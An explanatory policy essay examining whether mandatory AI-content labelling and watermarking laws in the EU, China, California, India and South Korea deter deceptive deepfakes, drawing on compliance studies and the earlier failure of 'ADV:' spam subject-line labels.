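# Whether mandatory AI-content labels deter covert misuse

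## What labelling laws require, and of whom

AI-content labelling laws require people or companies to disclose when a text, image, recording or video came from artificial intelligence. Broad rules took effect in China in September 2025, South Korea in January 2026, India in February 2026, and the European Union and California in August 2026. Some require a notice that people can see or hear, others a hidden signal that software can read, and several require both. Lawmakers usually give more than one reason for these rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), for example, list impersonation, fraud, misinformation and manipulation at scale among the risks that disclosure should reduce.

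Much of that harm comes from people who mean to deceive, and they have every reason to omit the disclosure. A labelling law can deter them only if it requires them to label their content, and many deceivers have no such duty. Someone must also notice the unlabelled content, identify who made it and enforce a penalty, often across a border.

### One video, several suspects

Suppose that ten days before a mayoral election in an EU city, a video on a large social network appears to show a candidate assuring a property developer that a building permit will be approved. The conversation never took place. Somebody made the clip by feeding a few photographs and a short description into a commercial video generator, then posted it without a label from an account with an invented name. Thousands of people share it.

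When a clip breaks a labelling rule, the party at fault could be the company that offers the generator, the person who made the clip, anyone who paid that person, the social network, or the people who shared it. This depends on which kind of disclosure each of them owed and on a fact about the maker that viewers cannot see.

### Labels, marks and guesses

A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption, an icon in the corner of a picture or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. A machine-readable mark is any signal placed in or with a file so that software can identify the file as AI-generated.

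One kind of machine-readable mark is provenance metadata, a record attached to a file of which tool produced it, when, and sometimes what edits followed. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, the tool signs this record cryptographically, so any later change to the record invalidates the signature. But the record is separate from the content itself, so a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is harder to lose because it is embedded in the content. In an image, it can be changes to pixel values too small to see. In text, it is a slight statistical bias in the model's choice of words, which a detector with the right key can measure if the passage is long enough.

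Providers can also keep records of what their systems produce. They can store the outputs themselves (logging), or store a compact digital summary of each one and compare suspect files against the collection (fingerprinting). Both methods work without a mark in the file but need the provider's cooperation.

A classifier is software that estimates, from the content alone, the probability that AI made it. It sometimes flags human work as AI-made and misses work that AI did make. When a maker has not marked its tool's output, classifiers and human examiners are almost the only ways left to detect that output.

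Covert misuse is the use of AI-generated content to deceive or harm, where the plan depends on hiding the content's AI origin. The mayoral video is a clear example, since a caption reading "AI-generated" would defeat the deception. Much undeclared AI use doesn't fit this definition. A café that illustrates its menu with generated pictures may break a labelling rule in some countries without misleading anyone about anything important. Other content does harm even when labelled, such as a sexual image of a real person made without their consent, which humiliates the victim. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate such images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, far above the ceiling for a missing label (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

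It is worth keeping these apart when reading enforcement statistics. A regulator could remove a million unlabelled posts, most of them soup.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out its labelling rules in Article 50. Article 50(2) binds providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and Article 50(4) binds deployers, who use an AI system in a professional capacity.

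Providers must ensure that their systems' output carries machine-readable marks and can be detected as artificial. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The company behind the video generator therefore had to mark the clip, whoever the customer was. In the guidelines' example of deepfakes on a family Christmas card, the family does not have to label the pictures, but the provider must still mark them. If the generator marked the clip and somebody then removed the mark, the company has probably met its obligation, though the mark's robustness could be disputed. The person who removed it did not break Article 50 by doing so, because the article does not forbid ordinary users from removing marks.

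Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but the guidelines exempt open-source components that are not complete systems, including bare models. Someone who downloads such a model and runs it on a home computer may be using a tool that nobody was required to equip with a mark.

Deployers, by contrast, must disclose deepfakes to the people who see them. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of official answers to common questions, sets out three tests for a deepfake. The content must closely resemble its subject, the subject must be something that exists or plausibly could, and the content must falsely appear authentic. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects AI-generated videos of politicians to qualify in most cases, and the mayoral clip clearly does. The disclosure must be perceptible without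 special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark alone.

The maker of the clip broke Article 50(4) only if they were a deployer, and the Act does not count people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity as deployers. The guidelines' examples of exempt use include individuals who, in a personal capacity, generate deepfakes and spread them on social media. On Garina's reading, the earlier draft left open the possibility that an individual might have to disclose a publicly shared deepfake on a matter of public interest. The final guidelines rule that out, but they do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could still read the exemption more narrowly.

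Whether someone must label a deceptive clip depends heavily on circumstances that have little to do with the deception. A local man who dislikes the candidate and makes the clip at home does not have to label it. A freelancer who makes the same clip for a fee does, because the guidelines treat freelance work as professional. So does someone who regularly earns money from an account full of such clips. A campaign consultancy is a deployer, but its individual employees are not separate deployers. A client who commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, but a rival campaign that ordered a deepfake and controlled its production probably is. The rule also covers foreign operators if they foresee that people in the Union will see the result.

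This exemption for personal use is sensible in a law that grew out of product regulation, but it poorly separates the people a labelling rule might deter from those it cannot.

Neither the social network nor the people who shared the clip are deployers, because merely distributing or sharing other people's content does not make someone a deployer. The guidelines encourage platforms to preserve marks and help users recognise AI content, but the AI Act does not require them to. Very large platforms have separate duties concerning deepfakes under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries.

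A deceiver could try to use two more exceptions. Deepfakes that are evidently satirical, artistic or fictional need only a light disclosure that does not spoil the work. This is little help to someone faking a secret recording, because satire has to be recognisable to count as evident. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label unless a human has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A fake news site could try to claim this exception, but the guidelines expect the name and contact details of whoever holds that responsibility to be easy to find, which would make it harder for the site's operators to stay anonymous.

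#### Dates and penalties

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Deepfakes generated before that date need no label, even if somebody posts them later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. Deployers and providers of newer systems had no such grace period.

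The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever figure is lower. The amending law takes its definition of a small enterprise from a 2003 recommendation that includes the self-employed, so a freelance video maker who turns over €40,000 a year would face a maximum of €1,200. The larger fines apply to companies like the generator's provider, which have little to gain from impersonating a mayor.

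National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules mainly where one company provides both the AI system and its underlying general-purpose model. In the mayoral case, the AI Office might therefore pursue the generator's provider while a national authority looked for the freelancer. According to *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 that cites Poland's digital ministry, the Polish enforcement office opened on 28 October and was the first national body of its kind in the EU. Common EU standards for marking and for interoperable detection were still in preparation on 2 December, according to the same report.

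#### The code of practice

A voluntary code fills some of that gap for now. Independent experts drafted it with the AI Office, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The Commission's page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes two sections that companies can sign separately, one for providers and one for deployers. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, judged the code adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Signatories get more predictable supervision and possibly lower fines, while companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

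The provider section requires at least two layers of marking for most content, because no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), another law firm's summary. Metadata must carry a digital signature and a time stamp. Text needs a watermark only if it is longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Providers must offer a detection tool, in principle free of charge, and by 2 February 2027 their watermark detectors must work together, so that a fact-checker does not need to try each company's tool in turn. Logging and fingerprinting are optional. This weakens deterrence, because a watermark can reveal which company's system made a clip, but connecting the clip to a customer usually requires a log.

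Large providers have begun to comply in different ways. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that Anthropic signed the provider section and started marking the output of its Claude models worldwide. Bonk (2026) reports in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* that OpenAI plans to mark only what its systems generate in the EU, including code, although the Commission does not require marks on source code.

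### China

China's rules assign responsibility differently. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its labelling measures with other departments in March 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*, by Bond and Ren, describes duties for four groups, from the tool's provider to the person who posts the content.

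Companies that offer generation services must put metadata (an "implicit label" in the Chinese terminology) into everything their systems produce. The metadata must identify the content's producer and include a unique number for the file. Watermarks are encouraged but not required. Companies must also add a visible, or "explicit", label where content could confuse the public, including imitated voices, altered faces and realistic generated video. The standard requires lettering on an image to be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, and allows an audio notice to be either spoken words or the Morse code for "AI".

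Before listing an app, app stores must check whether it generates content and review its labelling materials. Platforms must inspect the metadata of users' uploads and attach a prominent notice if it shows an AI origin. If the metadata shows nothing, but the user declares the content as AI-generated or the platform finds other traces of AI, the platform must tell viewers that the content is likely or suspected to be AI-generated.

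Finally, users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. The measures also prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels, or from supplying tools to do so. The only lawful way to get a file without a visible label is to ask the provider to omit it and accept responsibility for labelling. The provider then keeps logs for at least six months, so a user who does this to deceive people leaves a record.

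A private individual who posted a fake like the mayoral video on a Chinese platform would have broken the rules by failing to declare it, and again by removing the metadata. The platform would also have had a duty to check for signs that the video was AI-generated. This is much closer to a rule that could, in principle, deter covert misuse, though the platform's duty has little effect if the file arrives with no metadata and nobody there notices anything odd. The measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to existing laws and regulations.

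Bond and Ren judged the Chinese framework more comprehensive than the European one, but they wrote before the EU's code and guidelines existed. The gap between the two frameworks has since narrowed on technical detail, but not on who has a duty.

### California, India and South Korea

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden marks (latent disclosures) into images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool. They must also offer users a visible label (manifest disclosure), which users can decline, as the maker of the mayoral video would. An amendment of October 2025 delayed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms, which from 1 January 2027 must show users the provenance data they find in files. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each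 day counts as a separate violation.

India places its labelling duties on internet intermediaries. Amended rules in force since 20 February 2026 require services that help people create realistic synthetic audio or video to label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask users to declare such content, check the declarations by technical means and display a label. A network that fails to do so risks losing its legal immunity for what its users post, which is probably a stronger incentive to comply than a fixed fine would be.

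South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. They must tell customers when a service uses generative AI and label its output, and the label must be clearer when the output is hard to distinguish from reality. Fines go up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the science ministry promised not to impose them for at least the first year. People who only use a service to make a video have no duty under the Act. The mayoral clip would instead fall under South Korea's election law, which bans deepfake campaign videos in the 90 days before a vote, whoever makes them, with prison sentences of up to seven years.

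| Law | Whom it binds | What they must do | Penalty | Does it cover an anonymous individual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and professional deployers | Providers: machine-readable marks and a means of detection. Deployers: visible disclosure of deepfakes and of some public-interest text | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower) | Only if acting professionally |
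| China, labelling measures | Generation services, app stores, platforms and users | Services: metadata, plus visible labels where content could confuse. App stores: checks before listing. Platforms: inspection and notices. Users: declaration | No fine of its own; other laws apply | Yes |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users; large platforms from January 2027 | Providers: hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free detection tool. Platforms: display of provenance data | $5,000 per violation per day | No |
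| India, intermediary rules | Online intermediaries, with extra duties for large social networks | Labels and metadata; large networks must also collect and check users' declarations | Loss of immunity for users' posts | Indirectly: the network must ask for a declaration, and the main penalty falls on the network |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or offer services built on it | Notice to customers and labels on generated output | Up to 30 million won, suspended for at least the first year | No, though election law may |

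## The argument that labels bind only honest users

China's labelling measures oblige even an anonymous individual to declare an AI-generated video. Whoever faked the mayoral clip would ignore that duty, having already set out to sway an election with a forgery. Some critics of labelling laws think this settles the matter. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

1. A label defeats the purpose of deceptive content.
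2. People who mean to deceive will therefore not apply one.
3. A rule that deceivers ignore changes only what honest people do.
4. The rule therefore does not deter covert misuse.

Compulsory labels on commercial email met much the same objection. The objection is strong against a law that relies on self-labelling alone, but all five laws in the table above also put duties on companies. Those duties affect some of the argument's premises more than others.

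### Critics and defenders

The think tank ITIF, in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), called mandatory labelling "neither a reasonable nor effective solution" and urged lawmakers to build trust in digital content generally instead of singling out AI. *In Transparency We Trust?* (2024), a report by Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh for the Mozilla Foundation, comes closer to the first two premises. It gives visible labels a low rating, partly because bad actors can easily bypass a labelling requirement, but rates hidden machine-readable marks as fair, provided that good detection tools accompany them. The report therefore supports the argument as applied to visible labels but weakens it as applied to hidden marks.

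Other critics are more concerned with who bears the burden of labelling. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), expects it to "fall most heavily on people who are using the tech properly". Masnick's main example is text. A watermark can show that a model helped with an article, but not whether it wrote the article or only suggested edits, and readers who dislike all AI use could treat the two alike. The R Street Institute, another think tank, makes a related complaint in *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) about an effort in New York to force news organisations to label AI content. It expects the mandate to hit the smallest outlets hardest, though local newspapers seem an unlikely source of covert misuse.

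Masnick also believes that deepfakes have done little harm so far, which would leave little to deter. This is hard to reconcile with the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which says that the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented. The report also says that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited, so there is room to dispute the size of the problem but not its existence.

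Defenders of the rules often don't promise deterrence. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that Europeans have a right to know whether AI made or altered what they see, and that "transparency is how we protect trust", according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. A rule can serve that purpose even if every fraudster ignores it.

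Senator John Curtis, a sponsor of the AI Labeling Act in the US Senate, said in a press release, *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, that the bill would "discourage bad actors from using AI to deceive the public". The text of the *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) begins with disclosure duties for providers of generative AI, so the bill does not depend on bad actors volunteering anything, even though Curtis's claim sounds like the hope that critics mock. Another sponsor, Mark Warner, described the bill as a "disclosure and anti-circumvention model", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images to carry labels*. Warner evidently expects some people to try to get around the labels. A 2023 version of the bill never became law.

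Bruna Santos and Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses on video, welcome the EU's rules with reservations. In *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* (2026), they warn that "a label is not the same as protection" and list gaps in the rules that a deceiver could use. They want fewer exemptions and more binding duties, the opposite of ITIF's remedy.

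### Does a label spoil the deception?

A label would help with the mayoral clip, as long as viewers noticed it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four large platforms, reports that Instagram and YouTube show the label for some kinds of AI content only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. Someone scrolling past would probably never see it. The paper also cites user studies in which labels did not cancel the harm from AI content.

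Reposting can also remove a label. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe a fake picture of Donald Trump striding in front of a large crowd holding American flags. The original post carried a note that the picture was synthetic, but Trump's son reposted it without the note. People who saw only the repost were not told this, even though the picture's maker had disclosed it.

These cases weaken the first premise but don't help the defenders much. If a label can leave part of the deception intact, even full compliance would protect viewers less than lawmakers hope. A deceiver also still has no reason to add a label, because even an inconspicuous one brings some risk of exposure and no benefit. The second premise therefore holds wherever the law leaves labelling to the person who posts.

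### Marks that the deceiver did not choose

Leaving off a label takes no effort, but to avoid a mark that the provider puts in the file, a deceiver has to know that the mark exists and then either remove it or find a tool that doesn't add one.

The effort needed to remove a mark depends on its type. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company began adding Google's SynthID watermark to images alongside metadata in May 2026 because metadata is easily lost and platforms often strip it from uploads. OpenAI's public verification tool reports a mark if it finds one but gives no firm conclusion if it finds none, because somebody may have stripped the file. Removing the mark therefore doesn't make a file look authentic to an investigator, though the investigator then has to rely on weaker methods.

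Default marking will expose many fakes only if deceivers use tools that mark their output. Evidence on which tools they use is poor, and collecting individual cases would improve it less than one might expect. When a fake still carries a SynthID watermark, a journalist can check it in minutes and name a short list of possible tools. If the model added no mark, there is often no way to identify it. A sample of exposed fakes therefore exaggerates how often deceivers leave marks in and provides little evidence about campaigns that used unmarked tools, which are the ones critics have in mind.

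*Drowning in AI Slop* avoids part of this problem because its researchers identified deepfakes by eye instead of by looking for marks. They searched for posts on subjects such as war, floods and Trump, and a third of the deepfakes they found carried a label that the platform had applied. Platforms say they rely mainly on provenance signals and records from their own AI tools, although YouTube also uses an internal detection system. So a fair number of these labelled posts probably came from mainstream tools, and their makers had not removed the evidence. But many of those makers may not have been trying to hide anything. The unlabelled two-thirds could have come from unmarked tools, lost their marks on the way, or carried marks that the platform missed.

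Unmarked tools are available. Santos and Castellanos point out that once a developer releases a model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can download and run), nobody can make later users keep the marking. Some will fine-tune the model or switch the marking off. A patient deceiver with a decent graphics card can therefore use an unmarked model instead of trying to defeat SynthID.

The second premise is therefore right about labels that users must add. For default marks, it is right only about deceivers who know about the marks and take the trouble to avoid them. The mayoral forger might be a consultancy with a technician on staff or an angry man with a phone, who is less likely to do either.

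### The people between honest and determined

Under the third premise, everyone is either a deceiver who ignores the rule or an honest person who obeys it. Most undeclared AI content probably comes from people who fit neither description well.

Honest users will label their content once they know how, and the EU now offers official icons for this. Labeling by these users does not deter covert misuse, because they never intended any.

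Careless users haven't thought about labelling. They post a generated picture because it looks nice, or share somebody else's clip and drop the caption. A platform that asks about AI use at upload, or a provider that marks content by default, can change what they do with almost no effort on their part. Earlier audits of social media, which Rijsbosch and colleagues review in *Drowning in AI Slop*, suggest that labels reached at best about half of AI-generated posts, mostly because the creators had declared them. Many people disclose when asked, but many don't bother. Labelling harmless content also matters for covert misuse, since someone else can repost an unlabelled joke video as news. It would also leave investigators with fewer unlabelled posts to search.

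Engagement farms and undisclosed advertisers are motivated by money, and they seem the most likely to respond to a rule. One of the audits in that review, by the research group AI Forensics, looked at heavily automated TikTok accounts in August 2025. Creators had applied TikTok's own label to 30% of the posts and mentioned AI in the caption of another 12%. TikTok itself had labelled only 1%. If these operators were the deceivers described in the third premise, they should have voluntarily disclosed AI use in almost none of their posts. They care more about getting views than about being believed, and on many posts a label apparently does them little harm.

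Other studies found that AI labels can reduce engagement with a post. People who earn money from views will weigh that loss against the chance of losing their account or its advertising income. A company that runs undisclosed AI advertisements also has a registered address, which makes it much easier to fine than an anonymous forger. The EU's duty to label deepfakes also covers accounts that earn money regularly. A modest but reliably enforced penalty could plausibly change how these accounts and companies behave.

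Individual deceivers are harder to classify. The EU's personal-use exemption covers the man who makes the mayoral clip at home. Santos and Castellanos call it the most consequential of the gaps because it covers "viral, privately created deepfakes" and shifts the burden from the people who make them to the platforms. But someone who does this once, on impulse, is likely to use whichever app is handy and unlikely to learn how to remove a watermark. He may also have a job and neighbours, so exposure could worry him more than a fine. A mark that the app adds automatically is more likely to work against him than any duty to label the clip himself.

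A mark can also help where a label would not. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe a case in Spain in September 2023 in which over twenty girls, the youngest of them eleven, received explicit pictures of themselves that someone had made with AI. A mark or a provider's log might have helped the police find out who made the images.

Organised fraudsters already risk prison, so a fine for a missing label adds almost nothing to what they stand to lose. They also repeat the same trick many times, so it is worth learning how to strip a mark or run a model that doesn't add one. A cloned voice on a telephone call never passes through a platform that might check it. Labelling rules may make fraudsters' work slightly harder, but seem unlikely to deter them.

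State-backed operations have the same technical options plus protection from their own government. Some official use of synthetic media is open, however. Santos and Castellanos note that even the White House's account posts unlabelled synthetic imagery. Everybody knows who runs that account, so the labels are missing even where detection and identification are no obstacle. They also worry that countries with weaker safeguards might copy the exemption in Article 50(4) for uses that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crimes.

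The third premise is therefore wrong about careless users and people motivated by money, but roughly right about organised fraudsters and states. For individual deceivers, much depends on whether the tool marks its output before they make any decision about it.

### Do lawful providers mark their output?

The arguments so far for default marking hold only if companies do it. In early 2025, well before the EU's rules applied, most did not. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators. They picked most of them from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store. The rest were open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and let visitors try them.

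They asked each system for at least two images. One prompt was harmless ("A PhD student"). The other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or, if the system refused, of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They then looked for marks in each file's metadata, ran the publicly available detectors for watermarks and for C2PA records, and read the providers' documentation and any public code.

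Nineteen of the 50 systems, or 38%, used some machine-readable mark. The large companies that run their own models did far better than everyone else:

| Type of system | Tested | Marked at least some images | Of these, marked only some images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Apps built on another company's model, which they name | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Open models running on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
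| Apps using undisclosed models under their own brand | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 5 |

Without the five inconsistent systems, the count falls to 14, or 28%. Many of the marks were also weak. Twelve systems used metadata and only eight used an invisible watermark, including one that used both.

Visible labels were rarer still. Nine systems put one on the deepfake image, but five of them let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. That left four systems, or 8%. A watermark that users can pay to remove helps sell subscriptions, but it will not deter a fraudster who is willing to pay.

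The 38% could be too low. The researchers may have missed marks that providers don't document or offer a detector for, and where an app had no download button, saving the picture another way may have removed its metadata. They also measured voluntary practice, since no EU duty existed yet, so the figure doesn't show how many companies will break the law.

Marks were easy to avoid in early 2025. A deceiver needs only one suitable tool without a mark, and 31 of these 50 had no mark that the researchers could find. All 50 were easy to find, and the commercial ones offered at least a free trial. Making an unmarked fake took no technical skill, and people could do it unintentionally by choosing an app that didn't add a mark.

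Reliance on other companies' models helps to explain the gap between large and small companies. Almost all of the apps that named their source used models from a handful of developers, chiefly Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Some of these developers watermark images on their own sites, but the watermark often didn't appear when another company offered the same model. The researchers argue for building marks into the model, so that an app's operator would have to remove the mark rather than remember to add it. The EU's exemption for bare models leaves this voluntary.

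#### What has changed since

On 21 September 2026 a group that included all three of these researchers ran a smaller check for *Drowning in AI Slop*. They asked ten widely used tools for a hyperrealistic picture and a video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool could make both, so they got 17 files. Fifteen contained machine-readable signals of AI origin. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible watermark.

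The later figure of 15 out of 17 is not comparable with the earlier 38%, because the later check covered only well-known tools, which were already marking their images in 2025. The image tools of OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Runway and Elon Musk's xAI appear in both studies, and all five had marks both times, but the quality of the marks changed. In 2025 three of the five used C2PA records and one had a detectable watermark. By September 2026 all five used C2PA, and the tools from OpenAI, Google and Runway also used SynthID.

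It is much less clear whether the small apps, which accounted for most of the gap, have followed. The September check also came before 2 December, when the EU's grace period for older systems ended. Retesting the original 50 would show more than repeated tests of Gemini and ChatGPT.

Law does seem to influence large companies. OpenAI built a watermark for text and then withheld it, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). It had a commercial reason to hesitate, since 30% of users in a survey cited by *AI Watermarking* (2026) said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output. When OpenAI began marking text in the EU in October 2026, it gave compliance with the AI Act as the reason. This counts against the third premise. The rule changed what a law-abiding company does, and so changed the text that deceivers in Europe get from ChatGPT, even if they don't know about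 Article 50.

Formal compliance may still exceed actual compliance. Roughly 190 companies and other organisations have signed the EU's code of practice, but *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that Article 50 does not require an independent audit of the marks. WITNESS (2026), which helped to draft the code, complains that the code's most meaningful safeguards are optional and so are easier to sign than to enforce. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that some of the detection tools the law requires were missing when it took effect in August. A provider with no office in Europe or California whose customers value unmarked pictures has a clear incentive to keep supplying them. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig expected strict labelling to drive some users towards such providers, and the users who care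 most about hiding an AI origin would presumably go first.

The critics are right that a duty to label one's own content will not stop a determined deceiver, but their conclusion that labels bind only honest users is too broad. Whether labelling laws deter anybody else depends on how many tools mark their output by default, how often people recognise undeclared AI content, and whether the person who made it is then penalised.

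## An earlier test: mandatory labels on commercial email

American lawmakers faced much the same problem with junk email. Between 2000 and 2004, twenty states passed laws requiring a label in the subject line of some commercial email, usually the characters "ADV:". Most of the laws applied to unsolicited advertising. Others applied only to sexually explicit messages, which had to carry "ADV:ADLT" or something similar. People who didn't want such mail could then set their software to discard it.

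The laws had little time to work. Colorado passed the first in 2000, four states followed in 2002, and fourteen more in 2003. On 1 January 2004 the CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on commercial email, overrode them all. Congress left open whether to require an "ADV:" label nationwide, and asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, either to plan one or to explain its objections. In June 2005 the FTC voted 4 to 1 to advise against it, and gave its reasons in *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005).

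### What the state laws achieved

The best-known figure comes from April 2003, when FTC staff studied a sample of spam for false claims and found "ADV" in the subject line of 2% of the messages. This shows that the label had not caught on nationally, but it doesn't measure compliance, because nobody knows how many of the sampled messages needed a label. Only five states had a labelling law in force then: Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, South Dakota and Utah. About one American in twenty lived there, so if every sender had labelled mail to those states and no other mail, roughly 5% of messages in a nationwide sample would have had labels. But an email address doesn't reveal where its owner lives, so a cautious sender would have had to label everything. The laws also didn't cover all commercial email.

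The agency ruled out the possibility that the figure was low because email providers had filtered out labelled messages. Many providers told the staff that they had never filtered on the label, and only one, United Online, clearly said that it had. The head of a trade group for bulk email services recalled spam growing exponentially while no labels appeared in inboxes. The industry was not neutral, however, since 40 of the 47 industry comments that the FTC received opposed subject-line labels. More than half of the 57 individuals who commented supported them.

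Staff contacted the attorney general's office in each of the twenty states and found only one successful case, in California, where a court imposed a $2 million penalty. The complaint in that case alleged breaches of almost every provision of the state's spam law, so the missing label was one charge among many. Missouri brought two cases but could not serve the defendants with court papers. Six states said that the CAN-SPAM Act had overridden their laws before they could file anything, so the small number of cases partly reflects a lack of time. Arizona's legislators had expected labels to simplify investigations because a missing label is easy to see, but the offices said that their main difficulty was identifying and locating spammers.

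Other countries had similar trouble. In Britain, unsolicited advertising had to be clearly identifiable as soon as it arrived. A parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that most such email sent within the country broke this rule, even when it came from organisations that considered themselves law-abiding. Japan introduced a label in 2002, but spam did not decrease. South Korea required the Korean equivalent of "ADV" in 2001, and spammers responded with variations such as "A\*D\*V\*". The legislature banned those variations in 2002, then added a compulsory "@" sign, criminal penalties and higher fines later that year. The FTC knew of no study of whether the final version of the rule worked.

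The engineers who maintained email standards thought such loopholes would never end. Malamud (2005), in *Policy-Mandated Labels Such as "Adv:" in Email Subject Headers Considered Ineffective*, imagined a lawyer who wanted to obey the letter of a labelling law while hiding the label. A subject line could be 998 characters long, but many mail programs displayed only the first few dozen, so the lawyer put the label at the end. When the regulator demanded it at the beginning, the lawyer wrote it in Hebrew characters, which many recipients' computers couldn't display. Malamud advised governments that insisted on labels to put them in a separate field meant for software. China's minimum lettering size for labels on AI-generated images guards against a similar trick.

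### The majority's reasons and the dissent

The FTC expected law-abiding marketers to label their email and fraudulent spammers to ignore the rule. A filter that looked for the label would discard honest advertising and let the fraud through. Filters that didn't use labels were already improving quickly. Microsoft announced in 2004 that its filter blocked 95% of the spam sent to its Hotmail service.

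The commissioners also doubted that a label would help law enforcement. The CAN-SPAM Act already banned spammers' common techniques, such as false routing information and deceptive subject lines, and a typical spam message broke several of these rules. Adding another violation would not help anyone find the sender. It would mainly create cases against businesses that had forgotten the label but otherwise obeyed the law and were easy to find, like the café with the AI-generated menu pictures today.

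Commissioner Jon Leibowitz agreed with nearly all of this and still voted against the recommendation. He thought his colleagues had judged the label by the wrong standard. He read the debates in Congress as showing that it wanted to give people a convenient way to sort or delete advertising from legitimate companies, and he cited a survey in which 82% of respondents considered even that kind of bulk email unwelcome. Legitimate marketers, not spammers, had lobbied against the label, because they feared that people would not read their messages. And as filters removed more of the fraud, legitimate advertising made up a growing share of what reached the inbox, so a label that only honest companies used would become more useful. Leibowitz makes a good case for labels as consumer information, similar to the European Commission's case for AI labels on grounds of trust. But he conceded that a label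 would probably do little to reduce fraudulent spam.

### The label for sexually explicit email

Congress did require a national label for sexually explicit commercial email. From 19 May 2004, these messages had to have "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:" in the subject line and show nothing explicit when first opened (FTC, 2004). Offenders faced prison and fines of up to $250,000 for individuals and $500,000 for organisations (FTC, 2004).

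Early reports were discouraging. Collier (2004), in *Porn spam still not labeled*, reported that one anti-spam company's count of pornographic messages rose from about 2 million to 2.5 million per 40 hours in the week the rule took effect. Techdirt's *Washed Up Or Not, Porn Spammers Are Ignoring New Rules* (2004) described a study of the messages. Many senders had used the label or a misspelling of it. A misspelt label can satisfy a casual reader and still get past a filter. These senders also ignored almost everything else in the law, including the ban on faking the sender's address.

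About a year later, the lawyer Anne Mitchell, of the Institute for Spam and Internet Public Policy, said in Fox News' *Spam Still Flowing Despite New Law* that the legitimate adult industry seemed to have complied right away, while others had moved offshore or hidden behind hijacked computers. Critics of AI labels would recognise this split. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) acknowledged that the agency knew of no reliable statistics on compliance with the adult label. In the Fox News article, the market researcher Michael Osterman estimated that at most 7% of all spam complied with US law. Before the label existed, the security company MX Logic had found the required postal address and opt-out in under 3% of 40,000 spam messages, according to Route Fifty's *Spammers continue to ignore Can-Spam law* (2004). Both figures cover spam of every kind and duties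 other than the adult label.

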